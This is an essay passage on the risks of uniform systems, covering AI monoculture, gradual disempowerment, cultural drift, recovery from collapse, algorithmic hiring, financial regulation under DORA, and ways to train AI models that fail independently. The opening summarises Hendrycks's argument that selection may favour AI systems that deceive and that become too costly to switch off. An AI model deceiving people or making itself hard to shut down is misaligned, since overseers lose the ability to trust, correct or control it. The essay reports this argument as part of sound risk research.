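AI systems that differ in most respects could still share the traits that help them spread, including a tendency to deceive. That would be a monoculture of behaviour, but Hendrycks doesn't argue that it would make the systems break down. His argument is closer to Manheim's point about losing the ability to go back. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), a shorter version for Time magazine, he writes that once AI systems run power grids, the consequences of switching them off may be worse than people will accept.

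Selection by people doesn't have to favour selfishness. Breeders made dogs tamer, and customers could similarly reject AI systems that deceive them, though only if they notice the deception. Hendrycks accepts that developers have some economic reasons to make AI safer, but he thinks demand for performance outweighs them.

### Institutions that stop depending on people

The second argument comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that governments, economies and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they can't function without people. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers, whose wages pay for what companies sell. If AI takes over most of this work, governments and companies will have less reason to look after people. Some oil-rich states already show a milder form of the problem, because a government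 that doesn't depend on taxing its citizens can more easily ignore them.

Competition drives the change, since companies and countries that keep people in charge lose ground to those that don't. But Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that competitors would all adopt the same AI model or the same kind of organisation. A country could have many different kinds of companies, none of which needed human workers.

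Kulveit and colleagues' argument involves the loss of one kind of response diversity. Normally a government can restrain a harmful industry, and public opinion can restrain a harmful government. But they think similar incentives to replace people operate in the economy, the state and culture, so all three could stop serving people at once. An industry that has replaced its workers can also use its profits to influence the government that is supposed to restrain it.

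In this scenario, the economy could keep growing while people lost control of it, so its institutions wouldn't be fragile in the usual sense. Kulveit and colleagues point out that in the past, systems that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they relied on people. This dependence gave people some protection. Automation could remove it, making institutions both more robust and more dangerous.

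The scenario could also leave people less able to cope with an ordinary breakdown. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to invest less in human skills as soon as they believe AI will take over a task, even before it can. The skills needed to work without AI could therefore disappear earlier than the pace of automation suggests.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that worsens the danger but omit the feedback that would slow it, which comes from people interpreting what is happening to them, organising and fighting back. The objection isn't entirely fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest and expect AI surveillance to weaken it. But they give less reason to think that people would wait to protest until the surveillance was in place. Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the outcome safe. Jedlička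 thinks the worst disruption might come from conflict over AI that people expect but that hasn't arrived.

### Too little competition between cultures

The economist Robin Hanson also worries about a uniform world, but he thinks part of the problem is too little competition. *Our Big Oops* describes how hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single culture shared by the world's elites. Health, wealth and peace mean cultures now rarely die. Activists keep changing the shared culture, mostly for reasons unrelated to whether it can last, while the world also changes quickly. Hanson calls the resulting build-up of harmful changes cultural drift.

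Hanson's argument relies on an analogy with biology. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a reader's outline of a talk he gave in 2024, he thinks evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures.

Suppose there are 100 separate cultures, and each has a 10% chance per century of adopting a custom that will eventually ruin it. If healthy neighbours replace the cultures that adopt it, only about ten have the custom at any time. If nothing removes the custom, more than half have it after seven centuries, even though there are still 100 cultures. If there is only one culture, there is a 10% chance each century that everyone on Earth adopts the custom. So in this example, variety gives lasting protection only when selection removes the failing cultures.

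Hanson's diagnosis and the worry about competitive markets can both be right, because firms can compete fiercely within a world culture that has no serious rival. But they suggest different remedies, since weakening competition between firms would not restore selection between cultures.

Hanson's theory is hard to test, partly because people disagree about what makes a culture fail. He judges a culture by whether it can last and sees low birth rates as a warning, but a culture with few children may still change its ways or attract newcomers. Elites have also been fairly uniform before, as in Catholic Europe until the Reformation divided it, and online communities may now be creating new differences. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Hanson thinks cultural drift could eventually be catastrophic but would not necessarily threaten humanity's survival.

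### Why most disruptions end

Manheim adds that a failure becomes a collapse only if people cannot replace the failed system with a simpler one. People are often good at finding substitutes. After Japan's conquests in 1942 cut off most of America's natural rubber, American factories learned to mass-produce synthetic rubber, which met most of the country's needs within about three years. But they had working refineries, railways and power stations throughout, which a country in general collapse would not have.

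People have also recovered from far worse disasters than a rubber shortage. By most estimates, the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in a few years, yet farming, trade and government survived. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because most survivors could grow food with tools made nearby, while people in a modern city depend on distant farms, fuel and electricity.

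Bronze Age Greece suffered a more lasting loss. A small group of palace clerks kept records in a script called Linear B. After the palaces fell in about 1200 BC, the skill disappeared, and Greeks left hardly any writing for some four centuries. They then adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a neighbouring people who had kept a different script. Their recovery depended on a neighbour that did things differently, which a world with only one way of doing things would not have. Historical evidence on this question is also biased, because nobody would be left to record a collapse that ended humanity.

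Recovery depends on what repairs require. Let $w$ be the share of a country's factories that work, and suppose that a tenth of the working ones break down each month. Engineers could restart half of the broken ones each month if they always had the right spare part, but they find it only with probability $w$. They therefore restart this share of all factories each month:

$$0.5\,w\,(1-w)$$

Repairs outpace breakdowns whenever $w$ is below 0.8, so the country recovers to 80% as long as any factories survive. If each repair also needs electricity, which is available with the same probability, the share repaired becomes $0.5\,w^2(1-w)$. The country then recovers to about 72%, but only if more than about 28% of its factories survive the shock. If fewer survive, breakdowns outpace repairs until nothing works. Help from abroad can prevent this by supplying the missing parts and power, but it may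 not come if the same failure has hit every country.

AI could make recovery easier and undermine two of Manheim's assumptions. It might create enough abundance to make robust systems affordable, although competition could use up the surplus. It might also find hidden weaknesses in software, power grids and supply chains before they caused a failure. Manheim writes that if failures became easy to anticipate, people could replace expensive general reserves with backups for specific faults.

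That would be risky if the search missed something. In the missile-interceptor test, programs from many different AI models made the same mistake about circles, so an AI system checking software may well overlook faults introduced by another. A repair service would also be useless if it ran in a data centre that had lost power, as the cloud outages suggest. The service would need a different design and its own power to work as a fallback, and some people would have to know how to work without it.

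### The conditions for irreversible collapse

Five conditions would probably have to hold together for lost diversity to cause an irreversible collapse:

1. An essential supply such as food, water or electricity fails, and substitutes can't keep society going.
2. It fails almost everywhere, so no region can rescue the others.
3. The failure outlasts the available stocks.
4. Older methods and rival designs have gone, and people can't recreate them in time.
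5. Repairs depend on the systems that failed, and too few of those still work to restart the rest.

The real cases fell well short of catastrophe. People can live without glittering paint, breeders still had corn seed that resisted the 1970 blight, and the cloud outages ended before anyone ran out of food or fuel.

If the five conditions were independent and each had a one-in-three chance of holding after a major shock, all five would hold after one shock in 243 on average. But the conditions are probably correlated. A company under pressure to cut costs may give up its stocks, its second supplier and its training in older methods at the same time. Automation could encourage all three cuts, so multiplying separate probabilities may badly underestimate the risk. Nobody has good estimates of the probabilities or of how strongly the conditions are correlated.

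A catastrophe doesn't have to be irreversible. If food supplies failed across several continents for longer than stocks lasted, millions of people could starve even though the survivors still had the seed, skills and machines to rebuild.

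## What preserves diversity, and when is uniformity better?

Very few shared designs could cause a continent-wide famine, and people often benefit a good deal from sharing one. Variety also costs money, so we should know what harm uniformity does before paying to avoid it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the main objections to having every firm use the same algorithm, mostly in hiring, and argue that critics have exaggerated the harm.

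### Is a shared algorithm bad in itself?

The most common objection is that if every employer uses the same program, an applicant rejected by one will be rejected by all. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same. Suppose three people apply to two firms with one job each. If the firms share a ranking, the first hires the top applicant and the second hires the runner-up, whom the first turned down. If they use different rankings, two people still find work and one doesn't, though a different person may miss out.

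A single hiring program could still shut out a whole group, because one program is more likely to be biased against a group than ninety programs are to share that bias. But when firms use different programs, people can miss out even if no program ranks them low. Someone whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm hires a different favourite. Hedden and Raghavan find that either arrangement can be worse for a group, depending on what one assumes about the programs. They add that bias may be easier to find and correct in a single program.

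This defence requires a fixed number of places, of which each person can take only one. Film juries can all choose the same actor, so a shared ranking would leave more actors without a prize. Employers can also interview the same applicants, which is why Kim and colleagues' simulated employers could leave a fifth of applicants without an interview. Hedden and Raghavan, however, doubt that an interview is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job.

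They also consider what people can do to improve their own chances, and find arguments both for and against a single program. When firms use different programs, sending more applications helps, but richer applicants can usually send more. With a single program, everyone has the same test to cheat on, but an applicant who faces many programs may still find it worthwhile to learn how to cheat one firm's.

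Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information. Separate programs make different errors, so together they identify more of the good candidates. They also try more options. Suppose doctors choose between two drugs by looking at past results, and the better drug happens to do badly in early trials. If all doctors share their records, they may all drop it and never discover their mistake. If five groups keep separate records, and each independently has a 20% chance of dropping the better drug, all five drop it only 0.03% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan prove for a similar problem that separate groups identify the better option more often than one large group, provided the trials go on long enough.

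Both advantages depend on the shared algorithm being no better than each of the algorithms it replaces. A shared algorithm could instead average the separate algorithms' estimates. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared this kind of algorithm hired the best people, firms with separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms that shared an ordinary algorithm did worse. Hedden and Raghavan concede that the combined algorithm may be impractical, since including every recruiter's judgement would require consulting every recruiter.

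Their models measure how well a market picks people and include no shock that disables the shared program, so the defence doesn't cover events like the corn blight or the CrowdStrike failure. A system can be fair without being resilient. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), who oppose monoculture in hiring, imagine in *Algorithmic Pluralism* a society where one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and leaves out a different 1% each year. They accept that this society offers many people a chance, but a fault in its algorithm could affect everyone.

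### What standards are good for

Some uniformity makes a system more resilient. When fire spread through central Baltimore in February 1904, firefighters came by train from Washington and other cities, but many of their hoses didn't fit Baltimore's hydrants because each city had chosen its own couplings.

Products that share a standard connection can still differ internally. With standard couplings, a city can buy pumps from several makers. If AI services all accept requests in the same format, a company can switch models easily, so the standard makes variety easier to keep. But a flaw in the standard would affect every product that follows it.

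Shared designs also get more testing. Suppose every program starts with one serious flaw, and each tester has a 20% chance of finding the flaw in the program they examine. If twelve testers examine one program, its flaw survives 7% of the time. If they split evenly among four programs, each flaw survives 51% of the time. The chance that all four flaws survive is again 7%, but four different flaws would rarely cause trouble on the same day. Dividing the testers therefore makes it much more likely that at least one program fails, but less likely that they all fail at once. Most organisations do better with a well-known encryption method that experts have attacked for decades than with one they design themselves.

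Repairs spread faster too, because engineers can correct a shared program once for all its users, as they did in the cloud outages.

### A rule for deciding

Variety is worth its cost if

$$(q_1 - q_2)\,L > c$$

Here $q_1$ is the yearly chance that everything fails together if there is one design, $q_2$ is the same chance with a mixture of designs, $L$ is the extra loss when everything fails together, and $c$ is the yearly loss in performance from using the mixture.

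Suppose ten hospitals each keep their records on system A or system B. System A saves a hospital \$1 million a year compared with B. A breaks down for a week in 2% of years, and B in 3%. If five hospitals use B instead of A, the region loses \$5 million a year in savings, and the average number of breakdowns rises from 0.20 to 0.25 a year. If each breakdown costs \$10 million, that adds \$0.5 million a year, so $c$ is \$5.5 million.

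| What the hospitals use | Chance that all ten fail | The mixture pays if a joint failure adds more than |
|---|---|---|
| All use A | 2% | – |
| Half use B, which shares nothing with A | 0.06% | \$280 million |
| Half use B, and a shared part causes half of A's failures | 1.02% | \$560 million |

If the systems in the mixture share a part, the loss must be twice as large to justify the mixture, because the region still bears the full cost of variety but gets only about half the protection.

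The region can probably estimate the loss from a joint failure better than the probability of a fault that has never happened, so it can use the rule to calculate how much the mixture must lower that probability to justify its cost. If a joint failure would add \$1 billion in losses, the mixture is worth its cost if it lowers the yearly chance of one by more than 0.55 percentage points. Averages are a poor guide when a single failure would be impossible to recover from, as with the farmer whom one blight could ruin. In that case it makes sense to pay more for variety than the rule suggests.

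No single hospital has much reason to choose B, since it would give up \$1 million a year mainly to protect other hospitals' patients. Preserving variety therefore usually requires either a method cheap enough for one organisation to pay for or a rule that binds every organisation.

### Storing designs and buying from two suppliers

A design that nobody uses can be stored cheaply. Seed banks do this for crops. Scientists at a research centre near Aleppo had stored seed in a vault on Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. After leaving the centre because of the Syrian war, they withdrew seed from the vault in 2015, grew it in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent fresh seed back.

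Stored seed takes time to multiply into a useful supply. If each harvest yields 100 times the seed sown, turning one kilogram into 1,000 tonnes takes three seasons. The recovery from the corn blight was quick because companies still had the older lines. A stored design can also go out of date. Seeds frozen for forty years haven't adapted to newer diseases, and an old AI model needs suitable computers and people who remember how to use it.

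A second supplier is ready sooner but costs more. When IBM built its first personal computer, it wanted more than one source for the processor, so Intel let its competitor AMD make the same chip. That arrangement protects a buyer if one factory burns down, but not if the chip has a design flaw. To guard against that, the buyer needs a different chip, and probably different software to run on it. Buyers also need to check whether their suppliers share a source further up the chain, like the pigment factory.

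### Making similarity expensive

Regulators could charge firms for the danger they create by being alike. In 2009, the economist Viral Acharya proposed that banks hold more capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, when their risks are closely correlated with other banks' risks. International rules already require more capital from the largest banks, but the requirement is based on features such as size and links to other banks, not directly on whether banks own the same assets.

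Even a small charge for favouring the same investment would have led the two banks with 60–40 splits to favour different ones, making a joint failure a third as likely. If those banks had held less money in reserve, however, they could have avoided failing together only by each taking more risk, and a charge would have pushed them to do that. The regulator also has to know what the banks own and which similarities would matter in a crisis.

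Making suppliers pay for the damage from a shared fault gives them a reason to test more and release changes in stages. But a supplier can't pay more than it owns, and a fault that affects everyone may cost far more than that. Liability can even encourage uniformity, because courts often judge whether a firm was careless by comparing it with normal practice in its industry. Doing what everyone else does may then be the safest legal choice.

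### Supervising the suppliers everyone uses

Supervisors can also try to make a shared supplier safer without adding another. According to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*, European financial firms reported 3,383 major computer incidents in 2025, and failures at outside suppliers caused about 29% of them. Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption.

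The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. It requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to include rights in their contracts with technology suppliers, such as the right to inspect the supplier, move their data and end the contract. European supervisors also directly oversee suppliers they consider critical, and published their first list of them in November 2025. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that the list includes some EU subsidiaries, but that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited.

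The UK has a separate regime that selects suppliers partly by how much financial firms' business is concentrated on them and how important their services are, according to Mondaq's *EU–UK Financial Regulators Collaborate On Oversight Of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers*. British and EU supervisors agreed in January 2026 to share information and coordinate inspections. New designations of critical suppliers followed on 13 July, according to Mondaq's *Von Outsourcing zu Infrastruktur*, a German comparison of the two regimes.

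AI developers are moving closer to this kind of supervision. On 31 July 2026 the European supervisors set out in a statement how financial firms should manage risks from the most advanced AI models. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* notes that the statement gives developers no new legal duties, but their customers will probably question them more closely. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials discussing DORA in Paris in early December indicated that specialist AI developers could come under direct supervision.

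In terms of the rule, supervision mostly lowers $q_1$, the chance that a shared system fails. The right to leave a supplier also makes variety cheaper, but only if another supplier can take the customer. If a large cloud provider failed for weeks, its customers would all try to move to the same few rivals, which might not have enough capacity. It is too early to say whether either regime has prevented a joint failure.

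### Competition policy and practice by hand

Competition authorities can block mergers and stop dominant firms from locking customers in. This should help when a dominant firm is keeping rival designs off the market. Jain and colleagues also want authorities to look at competitors who share an algorithm, and cite lawsuits that accuse landlords of using one pricing program to fix rents. But more firms don't necessarily bring more designs, as the radio mergers showed. Splitting a market among smaller firms may also leave each unable to afford a good design or test it properly.

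People who can work without the automated system are another kind of reserve. In March 2019, attackers locked the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. Workers kept many of its plants running by hand, although some ran well below capacity at first. This skill disappears unless people practise it. A firm that spends one working day in 250 on practice gives up about 0.4% of its output, and a competitor that skips the practice has a small advantage every year. An industry-wide requirement removes that advantage. Airlines, for example, have to train their pilots for emergencies, so none can undercut the others by skipping the training.

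### Can training make AI models fail separately?

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) ask whether a developer with one dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same case. The models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to approve a loan. An applicant who can go to several lenders needs only one of them to get the answer right.

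Some errors come from gaps in the data. Suppose 1% of borrowers are beekeepers, whose income looks odd, and a model can learn that beekeepers repay their loans only if its data includes one. The chance that $n$ past borrowers include no beekeeper is $0.99^n$:

| Past borrowers in the data | Chance that none is a beekeeper |
|---|---|
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |
| 460 | 1% |
| 690 | 0.1% |

If the data contains no beekeeper, every lender's model may reject all beekeepers, whether there are two lenders or ten. Cohen and colleagues prove that no training method can avoid this in general. For some problems, reducing the chance of a joint failure on a particular case to $\gamma$ takes at least on the order of $\log(1/\gamma)$ times the data that an accurate model needs. In the table, each tenfold reduction in that chance takes about 230 more borrowers. The bound is a worst-case result, so most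 problems may need less data.

Other errors come from chance in the training itself, which usually involves random numbers. If most random numbers would lead to the right answer, training each model with fresh ones can help. Cohen and colleagues prove this for stable training methods, where a new set of data from the same source would rarely change the answer as long as the random numbers stayed the same. Let $q$ be the chance that one model gets a case wrong, which must be below one half, and $\rho$ the chance that new data would change its answer. Then, with a probability of at least $1-\sqrt{\rho}$ over the data the developer happens to get, the chance that all $k$ models are wrong is at most

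$$(2q + \sqrt{\rho})^k$$

If $q$ is 5% and $\rho$ is 1%, at least 90% of possible data sets give three models that all fail together at most 0.8% of the time. The theorem doesn't cover the other data sets. This stability also requires a lot of data, so a developer who doesn't need it for other reasons will usually do better by training each model on separate data.

Even dividing a limited amount of data between models can reduce joint failures. Suppose a model trained on all the data is wrong on 4% of cases, while two models trained on half the data are each wrong on 6%. Two lenders who share the better model both fail on 4% of applicants. If half of each weaker model's errors coincide with the other's, lenders who use one each both fail on only 3%. Cohen and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that dividing the data can have this effect, at least when some rule the models could learn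 is perfectly accurate. However, each model makes more errors, which is the same tradeoff the hospitals faced.

Companies that build on the same base model have less room to differ. Suppose a base model has a 20% chance of a blind spot for a certain kind of applicant. Products built on a model with the blind spot are wrong about that applicant half the time, and other products are always right, so each product is wrong 10% of the time overall. Three products built on separately trained base models are all wrong at once 0.1% of the time, but three built on one base model are all wrong at once 2.5% of the time. Further training of the base model generally can't remove the blind spot.

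Choosing models from different developers can therefore help more than training one model several times. This is consistent with the tests of AI-written programs. But different developers may still have similar gaps in their data. Tieman and Markou found that models that arrange their text differently share fewer errors, but didn't test whether a group of such models is more reliable.

### Different names over the same parts

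A company can satisfy a rule that requires two suppliers by hiring two firms that rent the same model. Jain and colleagues therefore count decision-makers as separate only if their decisions differ. They cite a finding that more than 60% of the hundred largest American companies used the same service to screen CVs. Because each employer sees only its own rejections, Jain and colleagues want regulators to collect results from many employers and check whether the same people are rejected by all of them.

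An auditor could start by asking suppliers which base models, data and data centres they rely on. Some suppliers won't know, because their own suppliers haven't told them, so the auditor also needs to test the systems. Suppose three lenders' systems receive the same 1,000 invented loan applications, all of which should be approved, and each system wrongly rejects 100. If their errors are independent, all three should reject only about one application in common. If all three reject the same 60, either the systems share a part or those applications are hard for any system to judge. The auditor can give those 60 to a system built in a different way. If it approves most of them, a shared part becomes the more likely explanation.

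Comparing how systems write may take fewer resources, but a careless comparison can mislead. When Tieman and Markou compared models using plain file compression, pairs that looked more different shared slightly more errors. The relationship reversed only after they corrected for the results with shuffled characters.

None of these tests would reveal that the systems share a data centre, because they answer normally as long as it is running. To find that kind of dependence, someone has to switch off a supplier for an afternoon and see whether the backup still works.
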